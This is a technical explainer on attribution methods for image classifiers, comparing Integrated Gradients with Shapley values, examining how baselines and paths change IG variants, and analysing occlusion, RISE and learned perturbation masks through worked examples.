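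Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two rules on $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3), with baseline (0, 0). The score to divide is 1.

The straight path consists of the points $(t, 3t)$. The first input is always the smaller one, so the gradient stays (1, 0) and IG gives (1, 0).

The Shapley value averages each input's contribution over the two orders in which the inputs can switch. If the first input switches first, the score stays at $\min(1, 0) = 0$, and the second input is credited with 1 for then raising it to $\min(1, 3) = 1$. If the second input switches first, the score stays at $\min(0, 3) = 0$, and the first input is credited with 1. The average is (1/2, 1/2).

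IG credits the input that limits the score, while the Shapley value credits both because the score stays at zero if either is missing. The symmetry axiom doesn't rule out either answer, because the inputs have different values in the image. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

A small change in the image can also alter IG's attributions much more than the Shapley value's. At (2.9, 3), IG gives (2.9, 0). At (3.1, 3), where the second input is now the smaller one, it gives (0, 3). The Shapley value only moves from (1.45, 1.45) to (1.5, 1.5). In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) trace this kind of instability to the jumps in the gradient that ReLU and max functions cause. They also prove a bound for smooth networks with pixel values from 0 to 1. If every derivative is at most $M$ in size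 and the gradient is Lipschitz continuous with constant $L$, then moving the image by a distance $d$ changes any pixel's IG attribution by at most $(M + L/2)\,d$.

The jump also violates demand monotonicity, another principle from cost sharing. If a score never falls when an input rises, raising that input in the image should not reduce its attribution. Here, raising the first input from 2.9 to 3.1 cuts its IG attribution from 2.9 to 0. *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (2021) lists demand monotonicity among the axioms of the Shapley value with a fixed baseline. Its list for IG differs only in replacing demand monotonicity with proportionality. If a score depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, proportionality requires each attribution to be proportional to the input's value.

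For the function $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at (1, 2), IG divides the score of 27 into 9 and 18, in proportion to the inputs, while the Shapley value gives 10 and 17. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) describes proportionality as desirable in computer vision, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that at first glance it makes more sense for dividing costs than for explaining models.

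The Shapley value is also slow to compute for images. Sundararajan and colleagues note that a picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs even without colour, and adding the pixels one at a time in a single order takes about 10,000 runs of the network. The intermediate images mix pixels from the photograph and the baseline, and may be unlike any in the network's training data. Methods such as KernelSHAP estimate the Shapley value from a sample of these mixtures.

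The name "Shapley value" also covers several methods. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) call the version with a fixed baseline Baseline Shapley. Other versions replace missing inputs differently and can give credit to inputs that the model doesn't use. Suppose two pixels are equal in every training image and average 0.5, and the score is the first pixel's value, $x_1$. One version replaces a missing pixel with its expected value given the pixels that are present. For the image (1, 1), learning either pixel raises the expected score from 0.5 to 1, so each pixel gets 0.25. Baseline Shapley gives the second pixel zero because the score doesn't depend on it.

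### Is Integrated Gradients the only method that fits?

Sundararajan and colleagues argued that IG is unique. They first cited a 2004 theorem by the economist Eric Friedman to claim that only path methods always satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness. They then offered a proof that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

They conceded that averages over several paths satisfy the same axioms. If two sets of attributions each add up to $S(x) - S(x')$, for example, so does their average. Baseline Shapley is such an average, because each order of switching follows a path along the edges of the box between the baseline and the image. Two methods can therefore satisfy all six axioms and still disagree, as they do on $\min(x_1, x_2)$.

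Lundstrom and colleagues found that Friedman's theorem does not apply to attribution methods for classifiers. The theorem assumes that the cost is zero when there is no demand, has continuous derivatives, and never falls when a demand rises. It also requires every cost share to be zero or positive. Under these conditions, the only methods that satisfy completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) are monotone path methods and their averages. A path is monotone if no input reverses direction along it. Classifiers don't meet these conditions, because a classifier's score can fall as a pixel brightens, so an attribution method has to allow negative values.

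Their counterexample uses the score $x_1 x_2$, with baseline (0, 0) and image (1, 0), and a path that detours from (0, 0) through (0, 1) and (1, 1) to (1, 0). On the first segment, $x_1$ is zero, so the score doesn't change. On the second, $x_1$ rises and receives an attribution of 1. On the third, $x_2$ falls back to zero and receives −1. No monotone path can produce the resulting attribution, (1, −1), because neither derivative is negative in this region. The detour still satisfies all four axioms that were supposed to exclude it.

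A detour can even violate sensitivity (a), which Sundararajan and colleagues believed followed from completeness. With the score $x_1(1 - x_2)$, the same path gives (0, 1). The second pixel gets all the credit, although only the first differs between the baseline and the image.

To exclude such detours, Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which says that no attribution may be negative if the score never falls as any input moves from its baseline value towards its image value. For scores with continuous derivatives, this axiom together with completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) leaves only monotone path methods and their averages. The proof adds a steep linear function to the score so that the sum always rises, applies Friedman's theorem to the sum, and then uses linearity to subtract the added function's attributions. The result extends to ReLU networks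 wherever the attributions exist, provided that almost none of the paths run along kinks.

The original error is less serious if path methods can include detours, because the counterexample is then itself a path method and doesn't refute the claim. Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether every method that satisfies the original four axioms is an average of paths of some kind. They also note that paths that reverse are useful for attributing a score to neurons inside the network, because a neuron's activation may rise and fall as the image fades in.

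The symmetry argument has a separate gap. Lerma and Lucas point out that preserving symmetry places no restriction on inputs that start or end at different values. It only requires two inputs to move together if they start at the same value and end at the same value. A curved path can break symmetry by moving such inputs separately. For the score $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), with baseline (0, 0), the path $x_2 = x_1^2$ gives attributions of 1/3 and 2/3, although the two inputs are interchangeable.

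Lerma and Lucas construct a path that is straight where symmetry requires it and curved elsewhere. The path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is a straight line, while the path from (0, 0) to (1, 2) is the curve $(t^2,\ t^2 + t)$. At $t = 0.5$, this curve passes through (0.25, 0.75), whereas the straight line passes through (0.5, 1). For the score $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 2), IG gives 1 to each input, while the curve gives 7/6 and 5/6. Both methods satisfy the symmetry axiom as Sundararajan and colleagues worded it. Lerma and Lucas admit that their path is artificial and would not abandon straight lines without justification.

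The original claims still circulate. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) repeats that IG is the only path method that satisfies symmetry for every function, and a forum post, *Interpretability*, bases its argument for IG on Friedman's theorem.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn found that strengthening the symmetry axiom was not enough to single out IG, but adding affine scale invariance is. This axiom requires that attributions stay the same when units change, such as when pixel values are rescaled from 0–255 to 0–1.

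This closes the gap because it forces the path to have the same shape for every image. If every pixel of the image differs from the baseline, we can choose units in which the baseline is all zeros and the image all ones. Every pixel then goes from zero to one, so symmetry requires all pixels to be equal at each point on the path, which makes the path a straight line. Converting back to the original units stretches the path but keeps it straight.

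Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give four sets of conditions that single out IG:

| Methods considered | Conditions that leave only IG |
|---|---|
| methods that use a single monotone path | symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| all methods with a baseline | completeness, linearity, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity, proportionality |
| all methods with a baseline | completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b), non-decreasing positivity, symmetric monotonicity |
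| all methods with a baseline, for very smooth (analytic) scores | a fixed rule for products of powers, continuity under Taylor approximation |

The set of axioms based on proportionality repairs an earlier claim by Sundararajan and Najmi, whose proof also borrowed from cost sharing. Lundstrom and colleagues had refuted a step in that proof with a rule for a single input that returns $S(x') - S(x)$. This rule satisfies linearity and affine scale invariance, but its attribution always has the wrong sign.

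Symmetric monotonicity requires that if one input's derivative is nowhere greater than another's between the baseline and the image, its attribution per unit of change must not be greater either. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$, the two derivatives are always equal, so the attributions per unit must be equal too. IG gives both inputs 9 per unit, while the Shapley value gives the first 10 per unit and the second 8.5.

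IG divides the credit for a product of powers in proportion to the exponents. For $x_1^{100}\,x_2$ at (2, 2), with baseline (0, 0), IG assigns 100/101 of the score to the first input, while the Shapley value divides it equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the equal division naive, given the structure of the function. But it is reasonable if the attributions are meant to measure the effect of removing an input, because setting either input to zero reduces the score to zero.

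These theorems are all sound, but someone who rejects proportionality, symmetric monotonicity or the restriction to a single path need not accept IG. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best attribution method exists, since no cost-sharing rule satisfies every desirable property. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) takes the user's choice of path as given and proves that its axioms then force the path integral, so on that view the only remaining decision is which path to use.

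## How much does a path attribution depend on its baseline and path?

A path method computes pixel attributions along a path from a baseline image to the photograph. The attributions add up to the difference between the model's class scores for those two images, so the total depends on the baseline. For a given baseline, the path determines how that total is divided among the pixels. Changing either the baseline or the path can change which pixels the map highlights.

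### What each baseline hides

IG gives zero attribution to any pixel that has the same value in the image and the baseline, because the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is then zero. The same holds for every path on which the pixel never leaves its baseline value, since $\gamma_i'(t)$ is then zero. With a black baseline, the darkest fur of a black cat gets zero attribution even if the network recognises the cat by its fur. A white baseline causes the same problem for white objects.

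Changing the baseline can also reverse the ranking of pixels by attribution. Suppose a score measures the contrast between a bright background pixel and a dark object pixel, $S = x_1 - x_2$, and the image is (0.6, 0.1). Because the score is linear, the attributions depend on the baseline but not on the path.

| Baseline | Values | Bright pixel | Dark pixel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | (0, 0) | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
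| Mean colour (grey) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Blurred copy | (0.35, 0.35) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Noise, first draw | (0.8, 0.3) | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Noise, second draw | (0.3, 0.8) | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |

The bright pixel ranks first with the black baseline, but the dark pixel ranks first with the grey baseline. The model's score is zero at both baselines, so the attributions sum to the same total and a completeness check cannot detect the reversal.

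The other baselines also have weaknesses. The mean of the ImageNet photographs is a uniform grey image, as Sarpong and Commey note, so grey objects get little credit. A blurred copy of the image keeps the large areas of colour, so a pixel in a smooth patch of sky hardly differs from its baseline value, and credit shifts towards edges and texture. With a noise baseline, the pixels that get little credit are scattered at random, but the map changes with every draw.

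*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared baselines for IG on 500 ImageNet photographs, using the network ResNet18. It used DiffID, the difference between a map's insertion and deletion scores, which track the network's confidence as pixels are added or removed in order of attribution. Changing only the baseline nearly doubled IG's score, from 0.156 with black to 0.304 with a blurred copy of the image. With the mean colour, IG scored 0.272.

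### Averaging over training images

Expected Gradients replaces the single baseline with the training data. It draws a training image $x'$ and a random point on the straight line from $x'$ to the photograph, computes the gradient there, multiplies it by $x_i - x'_i$, and averages the results over many draws:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\right],$$

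where $\alpha$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The attributions add up to the photograph's score minus the average score of the training images.

Expected Gradients gives the same result as IG with the mean image as the baseline if the score is linear, but not for other scores. Suppose the score is $S = x^2$ for a single pixel $x$, which is 0.5 in the image being explained, 0 in half of the training images and 1 in the other half. The mean baseline is 0.5, so IG gives zero. Expected Gradients gives −0.25, the average of 0.25 for the baseline 0 and −0.75 for the baseline 1.

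Averaging over baselines can also hide a contribution. With the score $S = x$, the same pixel gets an attribution of 0.5 when the dark images are the baselines and −0.5 when the bright ones are, so its Expected Gradients attribution is zero.

*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) compared Expected Gradients with IG on six ImageNet networks, using eight reference images per explanation. On every network, Expected Gradients had the better average deletion score, but IG did better on MAS-insertion, a variant of the insertion score that also accounts for the sizes of the attributions. Averaging over baselines therefore brought no consistent gain, at least with only eight of them.

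### Why the straight line collects noise

Integration smooths out some of the fluctuations that make raw gradient maps grainy. If the path crosses a ripple in the score, the ups and downs of the gradient cancel. They do not cancel if the path runs alongside the ripple. Consider

$$S(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2 + 0.001 \sin\big(1000(x_1 - x_2)\big)$$

at (1, 1), with baseline (0, 0). The two pixels are equal everywhere on the straight line, and the gradient there is always (2, 0). IG therefore gives all the credit to the first pixel. Without the sine term, which never changes the score by more than 0.001, each pixel would get 1. A path that raises the first pixel completely before the second crosses the ripple and gives about 1.001 and 0.999.

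Researchers offer several reasons why this noise builds up in image networks. Kim and colleagues point out that the straight line introduces every part of the photograph at the same rate. A tenth of the way along, the image is already a faint copy of the whole photograph, including its finest texture, to which networks can react erratically. Martino and Tschiatschek emphasise saturation, in which the score may change quickly over a short stretch of the path and then level off, so many of the remaining steps contribute mostly noise. Sarpong and Commey add that a line from a black image begins among images unlike any in the training data, where training has not constrained the gradients.

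### Paths that add detail gradually

Blur IG integrates the gradients along a path that starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and gradually sharpens it, so large shapes appear before texture. The method changes both the baseline and the path. Its attributions add up to the difference between the scores of the sharp and blurred images. Kim and colleagues find that its maps tend to concentrate on the outlines of objects, where sharpening changes the pixels most.

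Spectral IG, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, keeps a black baseline but also adds coarse structure first. It treats each colour channel of the difference between image and baseline as a matrix $\Delta$ and applies singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix as a sum of simple layers:

$$\Delta = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top.$$

Each layer is a pattern down the columns multiplied by a pattern along the rows, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ gives its strength. The path fades in the strongest layers first:

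$$\gamma(t) = x' + \sum_i \phi_i(t)\,\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top.$$

The factor $\phi_i$ rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a time $\omega$, starting at time $(1-\omega)(1 - \sigma_i/\sigma_1)$. With $\omega = 1$, all layers rise together and the path is IG's straight line. Kim and colleagues use $\omega = 0.4$. They justify starting the strongest layers first with a theorem that the sum of the $k$ strongest layers is the closest possible approximation to $\Delta$ with $k$ layers. As they acknowledge, the theorem concerns the images on the path and doesn't make the attributions faithful.

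A two-by-two image shows how the path behaves. Suppose the baseline is black and the image is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The strongest layer alone is approximately

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.17 & 0.72 \\ 0.72 & 0.45 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The top-left pixel overshoots its final value, and the black pixel at the bottom right brightens to 0.45 before the second layer returns it to zero. A black pixel can therefore get a non-zero attribution even with a black baseline.

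Kim and colleagues state that Spectral IG preserves IG's axioms, including symmetry. However, their proof is about rotating or mirroring the whole image, while IG's symmetry axiom is about two interchangeable pixels. In this example, let the score be the product of the two pixels in the top row. Swapping them never changes the score, and they are equal in the image and in the baseline, so the axiom requires them to get equal attributions. IG gives each 0.5, but Spectral IG with $\omega = 0.4$ gives the left pixel 0.28 and the right pixel 0.72. Blur IG can also break the axiom, because two equal pixels with different surroundings take different values as the image sharpens.

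Both methods keep linearity, since their paths depend on the photograph and not on the network.

### Paths that follow the model

Guided IG uses the network's own gradients to choose the path. It starts at the baseline and repeats three steps:

1. Compute the derivative of the score with respect to every pixel that has not yet reached its final value.
2. Select the pixels with the smallest absolute derivatives. Kim and colleagues use 10% of the pixels in their tests.
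3. Move only those pixels towards their values in the image, and add each one's gradient times its movement to its attribution.

When the path is chosen from the gradients, pixels with large derivatives change later, which helps the path avoid regions where the score changes steeply. The attributions still satisfy completeness because they come from a path integral. But they can violate linearity, since adding two scores may change the order in which the pixels change.

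For example, take the scores $A = x_1 x_2 + 2x_1$ and $B = 3x_2$, with baseline (0, 0) and image (1, 1), and let Guided IG move one pixel at a time. For $A$, the gradient at the baseline is (2, 0), so the second pixel moves first because its gradient is smaller, and the attributions are (3, 0). For $B$, they are (0, 3) in either order. If Guided IG were linear, the attributions for $A + B$ would be (3, 3). But the gradient of the sum at the baseline is (2, 3), so the first pixel moves first and the attributions are (2, 4). A Guided IG map for the average logit of two networks therefore may not be the average of their two maps.

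FRInGe, the method of Martino and Tschiatschek, uses the model to determine the baseline as well. Its reference is a prediction that gives every class equal probability, rather than an image. The method first computes a route from the network's actual prediction to this uniform one. It takes the square root of each probability, which turns every prediction into a point on a sphere, and follows the shortest arc between the two points. For a two-class network that is certain of "dog", the midpoint of the route gives "dog" a probability of 0.85.

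The method then searches for images that produce these predictions. Starting from the photograph, it repeatedly computes a small pixel change that should move the prediction to the next point on the route. It limits the size of each change and penalises speckled changes and rough images. It then adds up the gradients of the target logit along the resulting sequence of images and reverses the signs, because the sequence leads away from the photograph.

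FRInGe's attributions add up to the difference between the logits of the photograph and the final image it reaches, apart from numerical error. With the paper's settings, that error averaged about 1% of the difference for ResNet-18 and 42% for ResNet-50. The final image may not produce a uniform prediction, and the limit on step size tends to leave its prediction further from uniform. FRInGe can also break linearity, because a different score function leads to a different sequence of images.

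### Changing the weights or the units

Path-Sampled IG keeps the straight line and changes how much each part of it counts. Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, average IG over baselines drawn at random from the line between the original baseline and the image. A baseline that lies a fraction $s$ of the way along uses only the gradients from $s$ to 1. The gradient at $\alpha$ therefore counts for every baseline drawn from before $\alpha$. If the draws are uniform, these make up a fraction $\alpha$ of the total, so the average is

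$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \alpha\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

A program can compute this without random draws, using the same amount of computation as ordinary IG. The result still satisfies linearity and symmetry but not completeness, because the attributions add up to the image's score minus the average score along the line.

Kamalov and colleagues prove that the weighting cuts the variance due to noise to a third if the noise at each point of the path is independent of the noise elsewhere. They confirmed this factor by adding artificial noise to the gradients of three small functions, but did not test any image network. The weighting also shrinks the attributions. For a linear score, it halves them but reduces the standard deviation of the noise only to 0.58 of its former value, so the noise grows by about 15% relative to the attributions.

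The weighting also reduces the contribution of the part of the path that matters most under saturation. For the one-ReLU function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ with baseline 0, IG gives the input an attribution of 1 at both $x = 2$ and $x = 20$. Path-Sampled IG gives 0.25 and 0.025, which are closer to the raw gradient of zero at both points.

XRAI splits the photograph into regions and scores each one by summing the IG attributions of its pixels and dividing by its area. A region of 10 pixels with a total of 0.5 therefore ranks above one of 100 pixels with a total of 2. The map is easier to read, but it still depends on IG's baseline, so a completely black region gets zero when the baseline is black.

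| Method | Starting point | What changes | Axioms at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | many training images | average over baselines | completeness for any single baseline |
| Blur IG | blurred copy | detail appears from coarse to fine | symmetry |
| Spectral IG | usually black | strongest layers appear first | symmetry |
| Guided IG | usually black | pixels with small derivatives move first | linearity, symmetry |
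| FRInGe | image found by the method | path follows the network's predictions | linearity, completeness for a baseline chosen beforehand |
| Path-Sampled IG | any fixed image | later gradients count more | completeness |

### Do the newer paths score better?

Kim and colleagues compared Spectral IG with nine other methods on ImageNet and on collections of pet and flower photographs, using three convolutional networks for each dataset and metrics they chose themselves. Spectral IG had the best DiffID in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and network. It did less well on the two components of DiffID, with the best insertion score in six combinations and the best deletion score in three.

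On ImageNet with ResNet18, Spectral IG had a DiffID of 0.342, compared with 0.312 for Blur IG and 0.159 for IG. Much of the gap between Spectral IG and IG comes from the baseline. In the test of baselines on 500 photographs, Spectral IG scored 0.189 higher than IG when both used a black image, but only 0.010 higher when both used a blurred copy. With the mean colour as the baseline, Guided IG scored highest, at 0.332 compared with 0.325 for Spectral IG.

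Spectral IG does better on other metrics. It led on all three networks in a deletion test designed so that the shape of the removed area doesn't reveal the class. Its most salient pixel also fell on the object more often than any other method's. The paper says Spectral IG had the best overlap with hand-drawn boxes on two of the three networks, but the scores it lists show a lead on only one.

Martino and Tschiatschek also chose their own metrics. They compared FRInGe with ten methods on about 1,000 ImageNet photographs and six convolutional networks. The results for ResNet-18 show how the winner depends on the metric:

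| Score | IG | Blur IG | FRInGe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.415 | 0.563 | 0.492 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.178 | 0.096 | 0.130 |
| MAS-insertion (higher is better) | 0.443 | 0.577 | 0.597 |
| MAS-deletion (lower is better) | 0.359 | 0.276 | 0.264 |

FRInGe had the best average MAS-insertion score on five of the six networks, sometimes by less than the statistical uncertainty. Blur IG had the best insertion and deletion scores on all six. Martino and Tschiatschek suggest that replacing pixels with blurred ones, as this test does, may favour Blur IG. They also tuned FRInGe on some of the photographs they later used to evaluate it, so its scores may be somewhat optimistic. FRInGe took 55 seconds to produce one ResNet-18 explanation, compared with 3 seconds for IG with 300 steps.

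In an ablation, a test that switches off parts of the method, FRInGe without its two smoothness penalties scored below ordinary IG on five of the six networks, including ResNet-18, where its MAS-insertion score fell from 0.597 to 0.399. The route through the space of predictions alone was therefore not enough to produce the gain. Smoothness seems to matter a great deal, and Blur IG and Spectral IG also favour coarse structure over fine detail. Neither paper tested the other's method, so it is unclear which of the two new paths scores higher.

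### A defect or a question?

Martino and Tschiatschek consider the choice of baseline image arbitrary and think a better method should avoid it, and Kamalov and colleagues present their averaging as a remedy for the fragility of a single baseline. By contrast, Sarpong and Commey treat the baseline as the answer to the question "Compared to what?", so different baselines should produce different maps. For instance, an image of another class would be the right baseline for someone who wants to know why the network chose one class over the other.

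The second view is right that a reference cannot be eliminated. Completeness defines the total attribution as a difference between two scores, and the second score has to come from a reference. FRInGe specifies that reference as a prediction instead of as pixel values. Martino and Tschiatschek themselves note that a user could answer a different question by replacing the uniform prediction with a tie between two chosen classes.

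That doesn't justify every baseline. An attribution computed from a black baseline correctly explains how the photograph differs from darkness, but someone who wants to know whether the network relied on a black cat needs a different comparison, and can't see the mismatch in the map. The remedy is to choose a baseline whose comparison makes sense in words, and to check whether the conclusion holds with a second reasonable baseline.

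The question doesn't determine the path either. Two paths between the same images make the same comparison but can divide the total differently, so reducing noise is a legitimate reason to prefer one. However, a path that depends on the model makes it harder to compare networks. IG with a fixed baseline evaluates every network on the same images, so any difference between the maps comes from the networks' gradients. Guided IG may use different images for each network, and FRInGe may also end at a different reference for each, so a difference between two FRInGe maps can reflect the references as well as what the networks use in the photograph.

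## What do occlusion and learned masks measure?

Occlusion and learned masks edit the image and record how much the target score changes, so both measure removal effects. Anyone can check a claimed effect by making the same edit and running the network again. This confirms only the effect of that edit, which depends on how many pixels it changes at once and what replaces them.

### Sliding a patch over the image

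Let $x^{(R)}$ be the image with region $R$ replaced by some fill, such as grey. For each position of the patch, occlusion records the drop

$$D(R) = S(x) - S(x^{(R)}).$$

A positive drop means the region supported the class, and a negative one means hiding it raised the score. To make a map, a program can write each drop at the centre of its patch or give each pixel the average drop of all the patches that cover it. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) takes the average, using a 5 by 5 window that moves one pixel at a time.

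Zeiler and Fergus used occlusion and found that the part of a photograph that most strongly activates a network's features can differ from the part that most affects its prediction. In a picture of a car, the strongest feature in the fifth layer responded to text on the car, but the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel.

Patch size affects the map. Suppose a tennis ball is 19 pixels wide and the program writes each drop at the patch's centre. A patch $p$ pixels wide touches the ball at $p + 18$ horizontal positions, or 23 for a 5-pixel patch and 71 for a 53-pixel patch, so the larger patch can make the ball look almost four times its true width. *SAM* (2020), a study of how attribution maps depend on their settings, observed this growth with a ball of that size on a black background. When the patch was much smaller than the object, the maps tended to be blank because most of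 the object stayed visible.

The pixel values used to cover a region matter for the same reason that a baseline does. A grey patch over a grey object changes the image almost not at all, so the object gets almost no credit. Zhou and colleagues replaced the grey square with random pixel values, according to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016).

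Sometimes the code doesn't remove what its description suggests. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* adds faint noise to pixel values that are normalised so that 0 is the average colour, then clips them to between 0 and 1. The clipping has a much larger effect than the noise because it sets every darker-than-average value to the average. Moderately bright pixels hardly change, so the test mostly measures the effect of removing dark pixels.

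Occlusion can also miss evidence that appears twice. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, and the "dog" score is 1 as long as at least one is visible. Covering either dog leaves the score at 1, so the map is zero on both dogs, just as it is on the grass. This is saturation again, at the scale of whole objects. A larger patch lowers the score only if it can cover both dogs at once.

### Averaging over random masks

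Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide many parts of the image at once, in random combinations. RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) gives each pixel $u$ the average score of the masked images in which that pixel is visible:

$$A(u) = \mathbb{E}\big[S(m \odot x) \mid m(u) = 1\big].$$

To estimate this average, a program draws $N$ masks $m_k$, runs the network on each masked image, and computes

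$$\hat{A}(u) = \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[m(u)]}\sum_{k=1}^{N} S(m_k \odot x)\,m_k(u).$$

Each mask begins as a 7 by 7 grid whose cells are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The program stretches the grid smoothly to the size of the image and shifts it by a random amount of up to one cell, or 32 pixels. Stretching introduces values between 0 and 1, so the result is the average defined above only if we ignore the stretching, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes. Petsiuk and colleagues chose coarse masks because hiding pixels independently can change the score erratically and would require many more samples. They used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50.

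RISE can detect both dogs in the earlier example. Suppose each mask hides each dog independently with probability one half. The score is always 1 when either dog is visible, so RISE gives each dog a value of 1. A patch of grass gets 0.75, the probability that at least one dog is visible. The dogs get higher values than the grass because RISE also tests images in which the other dog is hidden.

The grass gets 0.75 although it has no effect on the score, so a RISE value means little by itself. Only differences within a map are informative, and chance affects these too. If a network gave every image the same score, the map should be flat, but with 8,000 masks of zeros and ones its values would vary by about 1% because some pixels are visible in more masks than others. Rescaling the map for display can make this variation look like structure. Petsiuk and colleagues report that some of their maps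 contain background noise, partly because of sampling.

RISE needs only the network's outputs, and its maps can still explain a mistake. When a ResNet50 classifier detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, the "cow" map highlighted the one black sheep.

### The deletion and preservation games

Fong and Vedaldi use an optimiser to find the region to perturb, which may have any shape and several parts. Their mask $m$ replaces pixels with a constant colour, random noise or a blur with a standard deviation of up to 10 pixels.

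The blur formula printed in the 2017 paper reverses the usual convention, in which a mask value of 1 keeps the pixel. It sets the blur's standard deviation to $\sigma_0 m(u)$, so a value of 1 blurs the pixel completely. To keep one convention, the standard deviation should be

$$\sigma(u) = \sigma_0\,(1 - m(u)).$$

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, write the blur this way.

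Let $\Phi(x; m)$ be the edited image. The deletion game looks for the smallest region whose removal destroys the score:

$$\min_m\; \lambda\,\|1 - m\|_1 + S(\Phi(x; m)).$$

The first term adds up how much of the image the mask removes, and $\lambda$ is the price of removal. The preservation game looks for the smallest region that is enough to keep the score high:

$$\min_m\; \lambda\,\|m\|_1 - S(\Phi(x; m)).$$

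The two games can give opposite answers. Suppose an image has patches A, B and C, and C never affects the score. One network gives a score of 1 if either A or B is visible, and another gives a score of 1 only if both are visible.

| Method | Either A or B is enough | A and B are both needed |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion of one patch (A, B, C) | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| RISE, each patch visible half the time | 1, 1, 0.75 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 |
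| Deletion game | removes A and B | removes A or B, not both |
| Preservation game | keeps A or B, not both | keeps A and B |

The deletion game finds both pieces of redundant evidence, which occlusion misses. But when the network needs both patches, removing one is enough, so the mask leaves the other untouched. A region outside a deletion mask may therefore be essential to the prediction. RISE separates A and B from C in both networks, but the rescaled maps don't distinguish the networks, because the difference between C's score and that of A or B is 0.25 in each.

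### Why the plain objective finds artifacts

The deletion game as written is flawed because the optimiser can lower the score without hiding the object. The mask has a separate value for each pixel, so many small changes can add up to a large one. If slightly greying any one of 10,000 background pixels lowers the logit by 0.001, greying all of them lowers it by 10. The altered images used in adversarial training also rely on small changes adding up.

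Fong and Vedaldi show two such masks. One drew structured swirls along the rim of a cup, and another put sharp artificial marks in the sky instead of deleting the pole. Replacing pixels with a constant value or noise produced these artifacts more easily than blurring did, because it can create sharp colour contrasts. The masks reveal a real sensitivity of the network to such patterns, but they don't show how it behaves on ordinary photographs.

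Three changes make such patterns harder to form:

1. The optimiser learns a mask of 28 by 28 values and enlarges it smoothly to 224 by 224. It therefore controls 784 numbers instead of 50,176.
2. It shifts the image randomly by up to a few pixels relative to the mask, so a pattern that depends on exact alignment stops working.
3. It adds a penalty on differences between neighbouring mask values, called total variation.

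The complete objective is

$$\min_m\; \lambda_1\|1 - m\|_1 + \lambda_2\sum_u \|\nabla m(u)\|_\beta^\beta + \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[S(\Phi(x_\tau; m))\big],$$

where $x_\tau$ is the shifted image and $\nabla m(u)$ contains the differences between neighbouring mask values. Fong and Vedaldi set $\beta$ to 3, which favours gradual edges. A fall from 1 to 0 in one step costs 1, while the same fall in four equal steps costs $4 \times (1/4)^3$, or about 0.06.

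They set $\lambda_1$ to 0.0001 and used the softmax probability as the target score. Without the smoothness penalty, removing one of the 784 cells would therefore be worthwhile if it lowered the probability by more than 0.0001.

### Searching with gradients

Fong and Vedaldi solve this problem with 300 steps of gradient descent. If the fill is black and the mask keeps everything, the derivative of the score with respect to the mask is gradient times input. Later steps compute the gradient at images that the mask has already altered, so they can account for larger changes.

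The starting mask affects the result of the search. Fong and Vedaldi report in *Supplementary Materials for “Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation”* that they tried starting with random masks and with masks filled with 0, 0.5 or 1. They got the best results by starting with a blurred circle in the centre of the image, just large enough to remove 99% of the score that a full blur would remove. If no circle was large enough, they started by blurring the whole image.

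Saturation is a likely reason why this works. Take the one-ReLU function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, with a black fill and $\lambda = 0.1$. The deletion objective is

$$0.1\,(1 - m) + f(2m).$$

At $m = 1$, the score is flat, so the only slope comes from the penalty for removal, and the search stays at $m = 1$ with an objective of 1. If it starts at $m = 0$, it stays there with an objective of 0.1, which is much better. Starting from a mask that already suppresses the score avoids the flat region. However, a local search may settle near its starting point, which favours objects in the centre.

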